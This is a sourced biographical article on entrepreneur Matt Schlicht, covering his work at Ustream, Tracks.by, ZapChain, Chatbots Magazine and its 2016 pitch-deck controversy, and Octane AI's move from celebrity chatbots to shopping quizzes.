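# Matt Schlicht: from chatbot entrepreneur to the creator of Moltbook

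## Who Matt Schlicht is, and his work before chatbots

Matt Schlicht is an American technology entrepreneur who started the online publication Chatbots Magazine and co-founded Octane AI, a company that makes sales software for online shops. He became widely known in January 2026, when he launched Moltbook, a discussion site where AI programs post and humans only watch. *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 of those programs joined within two days.

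Since 2016 Schlicht has called most of what he makes a "bot", but the word's meaning has changed. A chatbot is a program that people use by exchanging messages with it. In 2016 most chatbots followed a script. A bicycle shop's bot might offer one button for road bikes and another for city bikes, and give a stock reply to any question the script's author had not foreseen. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on a large language model, an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to understand and write ordinary language. They can compose a new answer to a question such as which bicycle will climb a steep hill with a child on the back. An AI agent also runs on a language model, but it carries out tasks. Lichtenberg distinguishes agents by their use of software, websites and tools such as spreadsheets and calendars. An agent told to get a bicycle by Friday could search several shops, place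 the order and put the delivery in its owner's calendar.

From 2007 to early 2016, before he turned to chatbots, Schlicht worked on live video, then on music promotion through Facebook, and then on bitcoin. He used little of that technology later, but he kept his contacts and his way of selling unfamiliar products to people who weren't looking for them.

### Ustream

Schlicht did not go to college. In a January 2025 post on X that Lichtenberg quotes, he wrote that in 2007 he helped take the video service Hulu out of its test phase. He also wrote that in the same year he used Ustream, a young live video site, to run a 72-hour broadcast of one person playing the shooting game Halo 3 without a break. The broadcast reached the front page of Digg, where readers voted on links, and the traffic crashed Ustream. Schlicht is the source for the whole story, including the claim that the broadcast was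 one of the first streamed gaming marathons.

He has given two dates for joining the company. He told the podcast host Andrew Warner, in *How 50 Cent, KISS, and Aerosmith are using Messenger marketing*, that he joined at 19, in about 2007. On X he wrote that he moved to Silicon Valley in 2008 and began as an intern who did whatever the founders needed. He could have been 19 in either year, since The Next Web's *Tracks.by eliminates the social media douchebag by automating online campaigns* (2012) gave his age as 23 in January 2012. Parr's *Bringing the Digital Revolution to the Music Industry* quotes a Forbes profile that may explain the gap. According to the profile, Schlicht and his friend Mazyar "Mazy" Kazerooni, then 19 and 17, got themselves work at the start-up "without even living there". He probably worked remotely first and moved later.

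Much of his early work was business development. He phoned record labels and entertainment companies and urged them to try live video. He told Warner that many of the people he called thought live video was for pornography, and that it helped when he could point to Snoop Dogg smoking marijuana on camera. The labels had begun to appoint heads of social media who did not know what the job involved, so he offered them free advice on Facebook and Twitter along with the video. Performers who were not yet famous were easy to get on the phone, and he says he worked with Nicki Minaj, Wiz Khalifa and Jason Derulo, among others, before the public knew them. Musicians who were used to scripts and editing found live video without them strange at first, but some discovered that they could keep an audience while eating cereal and answering the chat. Ustream's staff told them to read viewers' names aloud,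 because more people joined once they saw that the performer could see them.

Viewer counts alone were hard to sell, so Schlicht and his colleagues made slides that helped managers picture them. A slide would show a million viewers as 800 full jumbo jets or three football stadiums, and the team would say that the artist could reach the same audience for free. The numbers in his retelling are loose (a million people would fill about 2,000 jumbo jets of 500 seats), but the technique does not require exact figures. Warner, who had just watched Schlicht present Octane AI with one well-chosen screenshot, guessed that he had learned to present this way at Ustream.

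It is less clear how much Schlicht contributed to the celebrity business, because reports from the time give Kazerooni most of the credit. *The Tech Whiz Behind Lil Wayne's Curtain* (2011), a profile from the public radio station WEKU, describes Kazerooni courting rappers, fixing their technical problems in the chat rooms and then managing Lil Wayne's Facebook page, which grew from one million fans to 30 million in a little over a year. The profile does not mention Schlicht. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, also reported that persuading rappers was Kazerooni's job. However, *Tracks.by Facebook App Spreads Love For Lil Wayne, Trey Songz*, an article on the music-business news site Hypebot, describes both men as working for Lil Wayne. Schlicht himself made a fairly modest claim to Warner, saying that he sometimes made the first approach and that he and a few colleagues became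 friends with the artists.

Sources give different titles for Schlicht's job at Ustream. Ben Parr, a former editor at the technology site Mashable, called him the company's first product manager and credited him with a feature named Social Stream (Parr, in *Matt Schlicht Explains Tracks.By*). The notes to a 2016 podcast, BetaKit's *Hack To Start Ep. 115*, also list him as a product manager. Only his instructor profile at Udemy, a site that sells online courses, gives the title "first head of product". Parr used the lesser title even though he had reason to favor Schlicht, as his former roommate and an adviser to his next company. Schlicht could have been an intern, a salesman and a product manager at different times during his four years at the small company.

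Schlicht seems to have left Ustream in 2011. The Forbes profile, which already describes him and Kazerooni as founders of their own start-up, was in circulation by 21 October 2011, the date of MetaFilter's *The Social Media Guys Behind Lil Wayne* (2011). VOA wrote that the pair had left Ustream a few months before its own report. Schlicht told Warner that he stayed four years, which also points to 2011. Lichtenberg has him staying through IBM's purchase of Ustream, but he had been gone for more than four years when IBM confirmed the purchase on 21 January 2016, as *IBM Confirms UStream Purchase, Forms Cloud Video Unit* (Primack, 2016) reported. Lichtenberg may have misread a line on X about a company that IBM later bought.

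### Tracks.by and Hipset

The new company, Tracks.by, built software to do what the two had been doing by hand for Lil Wayne. Its main product was an app that ran inside a musician's Facebook page. It played songs and videos through YouTube, Vevo and SoundCloud, so every play also raised the artist's count on those services. The artist could leave the music open to everyone or require fans to press a button first, either Facebook's Like button or Tracks.by's own Love button. Pressing Like subscribed fans to the page's updates and could show their friends what they had liked. Fans who pressed Love and confirmed sent their Facebook data to the artist, who could then email them about new songs.

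The email list was the valuable part, because it let artists reach people without going through Facebook. Before the singer Trey Songz released two mixtapes, Tracks.by put a Love button on a separate web page for him, and more than 25,000 people signed up over one weekend, Hypebot reported.

Schlicht and Kazerooni raised $500,000 with a presentation, before they had a product. VOA credits the whole sum to the venture capitalist Shervin Pishevar, but he was probably not the only backer, since Hypebot lists a Menlo Ventures fund among the sources and Forbes mentions both angel and venture money. The app was free for musicians. Schlicht told VentureBeat that brands would pay Tracks.by for celebrity endorsements online, and Tracks.by would pay the celebrity and keep a cut. VentureBeat reported that Tracks.by worked with 52 of the artists on Billboard's Hot 100 chart, while VOA counted about 50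 artists with 150 million fans between them. These figures appear to come from the company.

Tracks.by also earned Schlicht a place on Forbes's 30 Under 30, the magazine's list of promising young people. The Next Web mentioned the listing as recent in January 2012. According to his Udemy profile, he made the list twice. The BetaKit notes, which are also friendly publicity, mention the honor but not how many times he received it, so only one listing is well supported.

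In the summer of 2012 the founders joined Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley program that invests in very young companies and coaches them for a few months before they present to investors at Demo Day. Hypebot's *Hipset Shows You The Music Content Facebook's Been Hiding* (2012) listed them in the current group that August, the same month Xconomy published *The Big Themes at Y Combinator's Summer 2012 Demo Day* (2012). Coinbase, then a small service for storing and spending bitcoin, was also at that Demo Day, and it is part of Schlicht's story again three years later.

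They built Hipset there in response to Facebook. A fan who liked a band's page did not see everything the band posted, because Facebook's ranking software chose what went into each person's feed. Hipset asked fans to log in with Facebook, then showed posts from all the musicians they had liked on a single page. Hypebot's reviewer, who used Facebook several times a day, found that he had seen none of these posts before. Schlicht hoped to make Hipset the main destination for music online, a sort of new MySpace. Van Buskirk (2012), in *Hipset Reveals Facebook Likes But Is That Really Your Favorite Music?*, pointed out that people's Likes were a poor guide to their taste. He had only 25, and 12 of them were friends, relatives or pages he had clicked for some other reason. Hipset ignored Facebook's data on what people actually listened to, which would have served him better.

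The larger weakness was that both products depended on Facebook. Tracks.by ran in a tab, a section of a Facebook page that an outside developer could fill. When Facebook removed tabs, the company had to find something else to do, according to The Next Web's *Music content startup Hipset signs Daughtry, Lil’ Twist, others* (2013). In April 2013 it relaunched Hipset as a YouTube network, a firm that manages many performers' channels and takes a share of the revenue. It signed 11 acts, including Daughtry and Rob Zombie, and sold advertising and product placements for them. It also offered a tool called Boost, which made fans subscribe to a channel before they could watch certain videos. Boost offered fans a similar exchange to the Love button, and it too depended on another company's platform.

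Schlicht told Warner that they had to shut the product down because the app stopped working when Facebook changed its APIs, the interfaces that outside software uses to work with the site. He seems right about the cause, but his account shortens the story. Hypebot's *Hipset Relaunches As YouTube Network* reports that Tracks.by was still running, free of charge, at the time of the relaunch. By then, Facebook's changes had pushed the founders into two new businesses in under a year, and neither the YouTube network nor the app lasted.

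Schlicht, Kazerooni and Parr also ran #DominateFund, which planned to invest $25,000 to $250,000 in each start-up it backed and use its investors' fame to promote them. TheWrap reported that the investors included Cortez Bryant, Lil Wayne's manager. By September 2013 the fund had dropped the celebrity element from its pitch, and Fortune (2013) reported hearing that few stars had signed up. But Schlicht kept in touch with people at the labels, some of whom went on to run departments, and he later turned to them again for Octane AI's celebrity bots.

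### ZapChain

In 2014 Schlicht moved into bitcoin and founded ZapChain with Adam McKenna. It began as a question-and-answer site for bitcoin enthusiasts. The staff of *Bitcoin Magazine* tried it that September and got 44 answers to one question, as they recounted in *How to Access Top Bitcoin Minds*. Members voted the best answers to the top.

In 2015 ZapChain added tipping alongside its votes. Readers could press a green "Tip" button beside each question and comment to send the writer a small payment, in preset amounts representing an apple, a coffee or a pizza, as CoinDesk described. The payments ran on bitcoin's public ledger, the blockchain. By November that year ZapChain had become a collection of communities much like Reddit's, except that members could earn money instead of points. A member could offer some bits, each a millionth of a bitcoin, to start a discussion, and writers earned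 more if the site featured their posts. *Zapchain Raises $350k, Partners with Coinbase* (Pick, 2015) reported a $350,000 investment from the venture capitalists Tim and Adam Draper and the Boost Bitcoin Fund, and a partnership with Coinbase that would let members buy and sell bitcoin without leaving the site. The rapper Talib Kweli sold an album on ZapChain for $12 in bitcoin, and Schlicht's music contacts may have helped here too.

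ZapChain lasted less than a year after that. Schlicht told Warner that the site did very well among bitcoin people but went nowhere outside that group, because everyone else found the currency weird and did not want to use it. This is plausible, since a tip only rewards someone who wants the money, and newcomers had to learn what a bit was before they could care about earning 500 of them. *ZapChain Announces the Impending Closure of Its Social Platform* (Gautham, 2016) adds that sign-ups and activity fell well below expectations and that the company could not raise more money. Schlicht thinks ZapChain was too early, which is consistent with the fact that ChangeTip, a rival in bitcoin tipping, was also failing. But CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Tipping Platform Zapchain to Shut Down* (2016) noted that Steemit, a social site that paid its writers through a different blockchain, was enjoying a controversial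 success that same summer. There was therefore some appetite for paid posting in 2016, so timing may not fully explain why ZapChain failed.

When ZapChain needed more cash, Schlicht sold advertising to one of its existing investors instead of asking for another investment. The investor was Boost VC, the start-up program that Adam Draper ran. Schlicht told Boost VC that he ran the largest community of blockchain entrepreneurs, and that it should pay to advertise to them because its next round of applications was coming up. Boost VC bought a sponsorship lasting about a month, for what he remembers as less than $10,000. ZapChain gave up no shares for the money, and Schlicht says Boost VC went on to invest in many of the companies it found this way.

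Draper still lost his investment in ZapChain, as Schlicht confirmed to Warner, though Boost VC later backed Schlicht again at Octane AI. Chatbots Magazine was already running when ZapChain closed on 31 August 2016, but in the same interview Schlicht presented his turn to chatbots as a recovery from the failure. He said that he sat down to write an article about bots rather than wallow.

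## Chatbots Magazine, the Bots group and the dispute over pitch decks

Schlicht published his article in April 2016, just as Facebook began letting any business put a chatbot in its Messenger app. Investors and software developers were excited about bots, though many could not have explained what a bot was. By November he ran a popular magazine about bots and the Facebook group where bot makers met, and many of the group's members were furious with him.

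### Why people expected bots to replace apps

Facebook launched the Messenger Platform, a set of tools that let outside developers run chatbots in Messenger, on 12 April 2016 at F8, its developer conference. David Marcus, Facebook's head of messaging, wrote in *Messenger Platform at F8* (2016) that more than 900 million people used Messenger each month. Developers could now reach them through an API. When someone wrote to a shop's bot, Facebook passed the message to the developer's server, where a program chose a reply and sent it back. Messenger displayed the reply as text, a picture or a card with buttons. Pressing a button sent another message to the server.

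Developers who wanted their bots to handle free-form text could add wit.ai, a Facebook service that turned ordinary sentences into data. From "red sneakers under $80" it might pick out a product, a color and a price limit. But Facebook did not expect people to type much. Seth Rosenberg (2016), in *How To Build Bots for Messenger*, told developers that people would rather tap buttons and look at pictures than learn which commands a bot understood.

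Bots appealed mainly because nobody had to install them. Smartphone owners had grown tired of downloading apps, and developers were paying more and more to find new users. "No one wants to install an app for each business," Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said at the launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook bids to transform Messenger app into platform for post-app era* (2016). Two weeks earlier, the technology analyst Benedict Evans had asked in *Chat bots, conversation and AI as an interface* whether bots might offer a better way to win users than the App Store. *Microsoft pitches smart chats with computers* (Bailey, 2016) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told developers the same day that "bots are the new apps".

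The investor Sam Lessin went further in Slow Ventures' *On Bots, Conversational Apps and Fin*, betting that the move to bots would be "far more disruptive and interesting" than the move from websites to mobile apps. Developers can't quickly fix a mistake in an app that sits on millions of phones in several versions, but a bot runs on the developer's server, where one correction reaches everyone, and it can treat each user differently. Lessin had a stake in the prediction, since he was building a conversational assistant called Fin. He also saw that the companies behind the messaging apps could change their rules whenever they liked, which Schlicht had already learned from Facebook at Tracks.by.

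Dan Grover, a product manager at WeChat, the Chinese messaging app that Silicon Valley hoped to copy, was one of the best-informed skeptics. Grover (2016), in *Conversational UIs*, counted 73 taps in Microsoft's sample chat of a customer ordering pizza from a bot, presumably including each letter typed. He then ordered a real pizza from Pizza Hut's WeChat account in 16 taps, six of which were for his PIN. The WeChat account had menus and web pages that showed the sizes, the price and the delivery address, while Microsoft's bot asked about each choice in turn. He called the purely conversational approach "ultimately a failed conceit", because businesses on WeChat had tried conversation for years and the features that helped their customers most were the ones that moved away from it.

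Grover agreed with the enthusiasts that people were glad to skip installing an app, logging in and entering payment details, but he denied that chatting had anything to do with it. Facebook's advice about buttons suggests that it partly agreed with him. Other doubters thought the technology was too weak. Julie Ask, an analyst at Forrester Research, told SiliconANGLE that bots good enough to beat the best apps were still years away, and the day after the launch, Fortune (2016) predicted a swift backlash.

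### The Beginner's Guide and the magazine

Schlicht told Warner that he had been experimenting with bots before Facebook's announcement. People kept telling him that bots were the future, but they couldn't say what a bot was when he asked. He decided to interview investors and people who built bot software, then write the best guide to the subject. He finished it quickly. The guide pointed readers to a video of the F8 conference, so he cannot have published it before 12 April, and Mutchler (2016) recommended it in *Chatbots Magazine* on 20 April.

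"The Complete Beginner's Guide to Chatbots" survives in copies on other sites. The fuller copy, *The Complete Beginner’s Guide To Chatbots* (2018), does not credit Schlicht and has some altered lines, but it matches a shorter copy, *The Complete Beginner’s Guide to Bots*, on the main points. Schlicht defined a chatbot as "a service, powered by rules and sometimes artificial intelligence", that people use through a chat interface. In his example, a customer who wanted to buy shoes from the department store Nordstrom would message it on Facebook instead of searching its website. The bot would ask what she was looking for, and she would answer much as she would a shop assistant.

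Schlicht argued for building bots on the grounds that people had begun to use messaging apps more than social networks, and that a business should go where the people are. But people opened Messenger to talk to their friends, and it does not follow that they wanted to buy shoes there. He called the opportunity "HUGE" but offered no evidence that they did, which is understandable a week after the launch.

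Schlicht divided chatbots into two types. One follows rules and understands only specific commands. The other uses machine learning, which improves from examples, and he wrote that it understands language and keeps getting smarter as it talks to people. This overstated what the bots of 2016 could do. Learning from conversations could also make a bot worse. A few weeks earlier, Microsoft had shut down an experimental bot named Tay because Twitter users had taught it to make offensive remarks. Elsewhere in the guide, Schlicht was more careful, advising beginners not to promise too much and to leave artificial intelligence out of a bot if they could not yet make it work well.

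The fuller copy quotes eight people, five from investment firms and three who ran start-ups. Several were cautious too. Josh Elman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, expected most early bots to resemble the recorded menus on company phone lines, only faster, and warned that it is aggravating to text a computer that keeps misunderstanding. Shane Mac, who ran a bot company called Assist, listed the hidden work, such as checking for errors and handing difficult customers to a human.

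The interviews also gave the guide its first publicity, because the people Schlicht had quoted shared it with their followers. He had expected the article to spread and thought it needed a "home", so he created a publication for it called Chatbots Magazine on Medium, a site where anyone can post articles. He asked readers at the end of the guide to follow the magazine. By his account, the guide became Google's top result for chatbots, and the magazine grew too. He then let other people apply to write for it, which gave him a steady supply of articles for little work.

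He started the Facebook group, called Bots, in the same month. On 2 November 2016, CNNMoney's *Bots are a little dumber than we hoped* reported that the magazine had 200,000 readers a month and the invitation-only group had 17,000 members. That week VentureBeat reported nearly 18,000 members and 400 authors. The figures are consistent, but they probably all came from Schlicht.

Schlicht still held to his prediction that bots would "completely kill" websites and mobile apps, and the guide's reading list includes his essay about it. But in November he told CNNMoney that "bots aren't Siri yet", comparing them to Apple's voice assistant, which was itself fairly limited.

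### The dispute over pitch decks

A pitch deck is the set of slides a start-up shows investors when asking for money. It usually describes the product, the customers and the founders' plans, so it would be very useful to a competitor.

In May 2016 Schlicht asked the bot start-ups in his group to send him their pitch decks and offered to help connect them with investors. More than 100 sent them. He did not tell them that he was founding his own bot company that month, Octane AI, which made software for building chatbots. Some of the people who sent him decks were building the same kind of product.

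Schlicht, in *Octane AI*, his announcement on the product-launch site Product Hunt, confirmed that he founded the company in May, as did a press release from Octane AI (2016). A critic using the name Pomi replied to the announcement with a more exact timeline:

- **19 April:** Schlicht creates the Bots group.
- **18 May:** Someone registers the web address octaneai.com.
- **19 May:** Schlicht asks the group for pitch decks.
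- **3 June:** He tells applicants that he has not forgotten them, and that more than 100 decks take a while to read.
- **2 November:** He announces Octane AI and its $1.5 million in funding.

Pomi was hardly neutral, but VentureBeat reported the same months and launch date. Schlicht does not seem to have mentioned the company publicly in between. The notes to his BetaKit podcast interview, from several months after he started the magazine, describe him only as its founder and editor.

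The backlash began within hours of the announcement. A member, Molly Ryans, wrote that the community "just got scammed", and Schlicht banned her from the group. He also closed the comments on posts about the decks. He told VentureBeat that the argument was taking over a group meant for other things, and that he had moved it to a single new post. The ban made the dispute over openness worse. Members protested under the hashtag #WAAB, for "We Are All Banned", and started or advertised at least half a dozen rival groups.

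By midday on Thursday, the day after the launch, Schlicht had posted a video apology. He said he should have told everybody about his company so they could decide whether to send him their presentations, and that keeping quiet was "a huge mistake". He also shared a months-old pitch deck for Octane AI and invited members to nominate and vote on new moderators, although he would decide which nominees went to a vote.

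Steffan Howey, who ran the bot-building company Lifecycle, had sent a deck in May and heard nothing from Schlicht or any investor. He complained to VentureBeat that Schlicht had held his competitors' information for months while secretly building a rival product. He also doubted that Schlicht had shown Lifecycle's deck to anyone, since Schlicht was looking for investors himself.

Howey was right that investors had not seen his deck, as they had seen none of the decks. Schlicht told VentureBeat that he had used them only to choose which companies to recommend. He chose about 20 and emailed their names to 35 investors, including people at Sequoia Capital, Lightspeed Venture Partners and Greylock. The investors picked the companies they wanted to meet, and he introduced them by email. Schlicht named several of the 20, including the travel bot Alterra and the polling bot Polly. The contacts were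 probably real, since he had quoted partners at both Greylock and Lightspeed in the guide. Even so, around 80 companies had given their plans to a competitor and got no introduction.

The introductions probably did not bring anyone money. Schlicht said in the video that some of the start-ups he had introduced got funding. When VentureBeat asked which, he cited Eva, a bot that sends gifts, and a second company that did not want its name published. The founders of both said that Schlicht had helped them raise money, but not through the email introductions that followed the call for decks, so no start-up is known to have got funding that way.

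Some people thought the founders should have known better. Mike Gozzo, a co-founder of the messaging company Smooch, called Schlicht's behavior "heinous" but said many members had seen it coming and sent their decks anyway. On Product Hunt, a satisfied Octane AI user argued that start-ups freely share their decks without confidentiality agreements and that execution matters more than ideas. That is sensible advice, but most people are choosier about sending their plans to a competitor than to an investor, and Schlicht had taken that choice away from the founders, as he said in his apology.

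The non-disclosure is therefore beyond dispute, but nobody has shown that Schlicht used the decks to build Octane AI. If Pomi's dates are right, the company had a web address the day before he asked for the decks, so he could hardly have forgotten about it when he wrote the request, but he is also unlikely to have got the basic idea from the replies. The idea was already public, since the founder of Chatfuel, a tool for making bots without programming, had described his business in Schlicht's own guide. The decks could have given him details, such as which features his rivals planned and which customers they were after. By his own account he read the decks closely enough to pick 20 companies, and he had five months before his launch to act on what he had read. Howey suspected him of favoring his own company but did not point to anything that Octane AI had copied.

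Schlicht had a conflict of interest either way, because he was choosing which bot companies investors would hear about while running one himself. He told VentureBeat he had learned to err on the side of full disclosure.

The magazine survived the dispute, and Schlicht later used it to find customers for Octane AI. When he spoke to Warner, about a year and a half after writing the guide, he claimed that the magazine had more than 1,000 writers and a quarter of a million readers a month, and that the guide had over a million views. The number of writers had more than doubled since November 2016, but the readership had grown by only about a quarter. He and his co-founder Ben Parr also hosted a podcast for Chatbots Magazine, where they recommended bots and promoted the Bots group.

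Enthusiasm for bots was fading elsewhere. The Washington Post, The Guardian and the news site Mic gave up their chatbots after finding that bots sent them limited traffic, according to Digiday's *Quartz forges ahead, but other news publishers shut down chatbots*. Chatbots Magazine was still carrying articles in the summer of 2018, when the makers of a Twitter trivia game linked to one from their launch page, according to Product Hunt's *Chatbots Magazine*. It is unclear how long the magazine continued after that.

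## Octane AI: from celebrity chatbots to shopping quizzes

Schlicht had kept quiet about Octane AI when he asked other founders for their pitch decks. He started the company in May 2016 with Ben Parr and Leif K-Brooks to make chatbots for businesses that could not program their own. Within about four years, the founders had switched from celebrity bots to sales messages for online shops, nearly closed the company when Facebook stopped allowing new bots on Messenger, and begun selling the shopping quizzes that the company still sells.

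### Three founders and a slide deck

Schlicht told Warner that the existing bot-making tools did not work well, and that every business would soon need an automated way to talk to people over messaging apps. He could program, but he called his code "functional and very ugly", so K-Brooks wrote the first version. In 2009, K-Brooks had created Omegle, a website where strangers chat anonymously. Schlicht expected celebrities to bring large crowds to his bots, and K-Brooks was the best person he knew at keeping chat software running under that load. In his launch post, Schlicht credited Omegle with more than 200 billion conversations. That would be about 70 million a day for seven years or more, so he may have been counting messages.

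Parr's job was to publicize the company. Besides working at Mashable, he had written a column for the technology site CNET and published *Captivology*, a book about attention. Warner wondered why Schlicht needed him, since Schlicht already had a magazine and plenty of contacts in music. But Warner admitted that he had wanted Parr as his guest, and Schlicht replied that this was his point. Schlicht found many of the early customers himself, though he preferred to work on the product.

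They raised their first money before they had built anything. Schlicht contacted Brayton Williams at Boost VC, which had backed ZapChain, with what he remembers as the worst slide deck ever. A day later Boost VC offered $250,000, even though Schlicht's last company was failing. He says the firm normally invested $20,000 or $30,000 in a company at the time. He thinks Williams and his partner, Adam Draper, moved so fast because they had known him for years and trusted him to work hard.

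The founders opened Octane AI to invited customers on 2 November 2016. The venture capital firm General Catalyst had led the $1.5 million investment through Phil Libin, the creator of the note-taking app Evernote. Brad Hunstable, who had founded Ustream and employed Schlicht there, also invested. The first customers included 50 Cent, Aerosmith and KISS, whom Schlicht signed with help from his old contacts at the record labels.

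### Why fans did not come back

Customers assembled a bot from ready-made features and added their own words and pictures. VentureBeat reported that the KISS and Aerosmith bots could invite fans to join a fan club, sell them merchandise or pass them to a human in customer service. A bot could also watch a YouTube channel and message every subscriber when a new video appeared. VentureBeat warned fans not to expect much intelligence from the bots. Schlicht argued that people already wrote to these Facebook pages every day and nobody answered, so a simple bot was better than nothing.

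In the launch post he repeated his prediction that bots would "become more widely used" than websites or mobile apps. A few lines later he wrote that Octane AI's own bots were not "ridiculously smart", because bots that completely understood people were not yet possible. He expected them to improve along with artificial intelligence. The two statements are compatible, since he gave no date for the prediction, but the bots' limits made the product difficult to sell. A bot that could not understand what fans wrote could do little that a band's website did not already do.

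The company opened to the public on 1 March 2017, with 10,000 people on its waiting list. It also released Convos, a tool for turning a blog post into a Messenger conversation where readers pressed buttons to choose what came next. Maroon 5, Lindsay Lohan and the Cato Institute, a think tank, were among the first to use it. Yeung (2017) wrote in *Octane AI opens to the public, launches Convos* that the industry had overhyped bots and that they were not consistently drawing people back. Schlicht agreed that "the vast majority of bots are not great at all", and he blamed developers who cared more about the technology than about whether anyone found it useful. Convos was free, and Schlicht said most people would not pay unless Octane AI was helping them make money.

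Warner, an Aerosmith fan, said he might look at the band's bot once, but would check Twitter, Facebook or Spotify when he wanted to know what the band was doing. Schlicht accepted this and said the company had been trying to change people's behavior. Most of its customers also did not know what to put in a bot or what to use it for.

The bots did work for one purpose, announcing new videos. 50 Cent's team at G-Unit, his record label, sent each new YouTube video to his bot's subscribers, and Schlicht says fans responded much faster than they did to email or social media posts. People would answer a message that reached them at the right moment, even if they would never go looking for the bot. Octane AI built its next product around this behavior, but for a different kind of customer. Parr later told the AI First Business podcast (2023) that the celebrity bots were good for publicity but "horrible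 for making money" because celebrities don't pay.

### Reminding shoppers about their carts

Forbes' *From Near Death With Chatbots To New Life In E-Commerce* places Octane AI's shift to online shops at the end of 2017. The company already had customers such as L'Oréal and GoPro, and Schlicht noticed that they wanted their bots to sell things. The bots were bad at this because they had no connection to the shop, so they could not tell which products a shopper had looked at or whether she had bought anything.

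The founders therefore connected their software to Shopify, which many merchants use to run their online shops. They called this Messenger marketing, which meant sending shoppers automated sales messages through Facebook Messenger, as shops already did by email. Schlicht found this much easier to sell than a bot, because merchants understood email marketing and he only had to persuade them that Messenger worked better.

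The main tool went after shoppers who put something in their cart and left without paying. It worked like this:

1. The merchant installs Octane AI's Shopify app, an add-on that lets Octane AI follow what customers do on the site and what they order.
2. The app puts a small Messenger checkbox, already ticked, under every "Add to Cart" button.
3. A shopper who is logged in to Facebook presses the button and leaves the tick in place. This gives the shop permission to message her, along with an ID number that Octane AI attaches to her browsing and orders.
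4. If she does not pay, the bot later sends her a message saying that she seems to have forgotten something. It includes a picture of the item, a button to buy it and a way to stop further messages.

Schlicht demonstrated the tool with Pure Cycles, a Los Angeles bicycle company. He said that about 75 percent of people who add an item to a cart do not complete the purchase, that the checkbox let a shop message more than 90 percent of them, and that 10 of every 100 who got the message bought the bike. At those rates, if 1,000 people added a bicycle to their carts, 250 would buy without a reminder and the bot could message about 675 of the other 750. About 67 of those would then buy, increasing the shop's bicycle sales by roughly 27 percent.

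These figures come from the seller and probably overstate the product's effect. Some of the 67 would have come back without a reminder. To find out how many, a shop would have to send no reminder to a random group of shoppers and compare their purchases with those of shoppers who got one. Schlicht also told Warner that more than one store was on its way to making over a million dollars a year from the bot alone. But Shopify (2020), in an article about the company's recovery, reported that all the customers in the private test had together made half a million dollars in new revenue by the time the founders were pitching the Shopify business to investors. Schlicht may have been projecting a full year's revenue from a few good months.

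The tool's biggest advantage over email was that shoppers did not have to type anything. Chatbot Tech's *A Review of Octane AI Messenger Marketing Platform* concluded that most of the benefit came from the checkbox rather than the chatbot. A pre-ticked box is weak consent, though, and some shoppers probably did not notice that they were agreeing to receive messages.

Octane AI also used Chatbots Magazine to find merchants. A link at the top of the magazine was labeled "Bots for e-commerce", and the staff looked through the registrations and contacted promising merchants. The founders later started E-commerce Magazine on HubSpot, a marketing service that showed them which articles a potential customer had read before asking for a demonstration. Schlicht gave many of the demonstrations himself because he learned what to build from the questions people asked.

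By this time he had become impatient with people who expected bots to hold a real conversation. He told Warner that everyone had seen the films and wanted an AI friend, but bots that "understand that they're alive" were "not a real thing yet". The interview is undated, but it must come from late 2017 or early 2018, about a year and a half after his beginner's guide. In it, Schlicht is excited about the new shop tool and does not mention the freeze that almost ended it.

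### The Messenger freeze

In March 2018 newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their permission. Facebook then stopped accepting new Messenger bots while it reviewed the outside developers who used its tools. Octane AI could not connect the shops on its waiting list.

The two main accounts of what followed disagree on several points. Parr (2024), in *8 Years of Octane AI*, dates the freeze to February 2018, while Shopify dates it to the spring. Shopify's date must be closer, since the scandal had not yet broken in February. Parr recalls that the founders were about to launch their Shopify app, but Shopify says they launched it just before the freeze and that shops already using it lost some of its functions. Product Hunt's *The makers behind Octane AI* lists the public launch under May 2018, which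 supports Parr. The shops that lost functions were probably in the private test.

Parr also writes that the company laid off half its team. Shopify mentions only that some people went part-time, the founders and several others took large pay cuts, and the company canceled some of its software. Both sets of cuts could have happened. Shopify had good reason to leave out layoffs because it was telling a success story about one of its own partners, and Parr had little reason to invent them.

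Schlicht told Shopify that Octane AI would have had to close if Facebook had not reopened Messenger within a month. Parr remembers having enough money for a few months. They called their existing investors and asked for more. In Parr's version, several investors paid to keep the company alive until Facebook reopened the platform. In Shopify's version, the founders asked investors to send money only if Facebook announced a reopening, and many did so right after the announcement. Shopify's version is more detailed, and in it the investors took less risk because the worst of the danger had passed when they paid. A lender that specializes in start-ups also provided part of the money the company needed.

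Facebook had already broken Tracks.by by changing its rules, and Schlicht had built another company that Facebook could shut down. The founders stayed on Messenger at first but concentrated on Shopify, where their most successful customers were. They told Shopify that revenue grew by 20 percent a month in the second half of 2019, which would have tripled it in six months. Parr writes that they eventually left Facebook completely to reduce their dependence on it.

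### The shopping quiz

In early 2020, investors agreed in principle to put about $4 million into Octane AI, but the deal was not final when the pandemic reached the United States, and other start-ups were losing their funding. Shopify reports that Schlicht took the National Basketball Association's suspension of play as a bad omen, but that the investors confirmed the deal and began sending money the same day.

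Merchants then began uninstalling the app to save money. Octane AI offered them a plan under which they paid only if the app earned them more than it cost. Shopify calls the plan a resounding success but gives no numbers.

In August, Octane AI (2020) announced that it had closed the round at $4.25 million, led by Bullpen Capital, bringing its total funding to $9 million. It had raised $1.5 million in 2016, so about $3.25 million came between the two rounds, presumably including the rescue money. The company introduced the "Shoppable Quiz" in the same announcement.

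In 2019 the founders saw that large brands among their customers were trying to make quizzes inside their Messenger bots, so they decided to build a quiz tool for shops' own websites. A skincare shop might ask what skin problems the visitor has, what kind of treatment she wants and whether she will use it in the morning or at night. The shop also asks for her email address or phone number, and the quiz recommends products that match her answers and saves the answers for later marketing. Merchants could write the questions and choose the recommendations without programming.

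In its basic form, the quiz was another script with buttons, much like the celebrity bots, though Forbes described it as "chatbot-like AI". It had a better chance of working because the visitor was already in the shop and had a decision to make. Schlicht compared it to the conversation a customer has with an assistant on entering a store. Forbes pointed out that the vitamin company Care/of and the shampoo company Prose already had their own quizzes. Octane AI made such quizzes cheap and easy for smaller shops.

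Doe Lashes, which sells false eyelashes, was an early success. Shopify reported that 24 percent of the brand's revenue was "directly connected" to the quiz. That figure is hard to interpret, because people who answer several questions about eyelashes are already more likely to buy some than people who glance at the page and leave. The answers also showed that more than 35 percent of quiz takers had never worn false lashes, so the company learned that it needed to teach many of its visitors how to use them.

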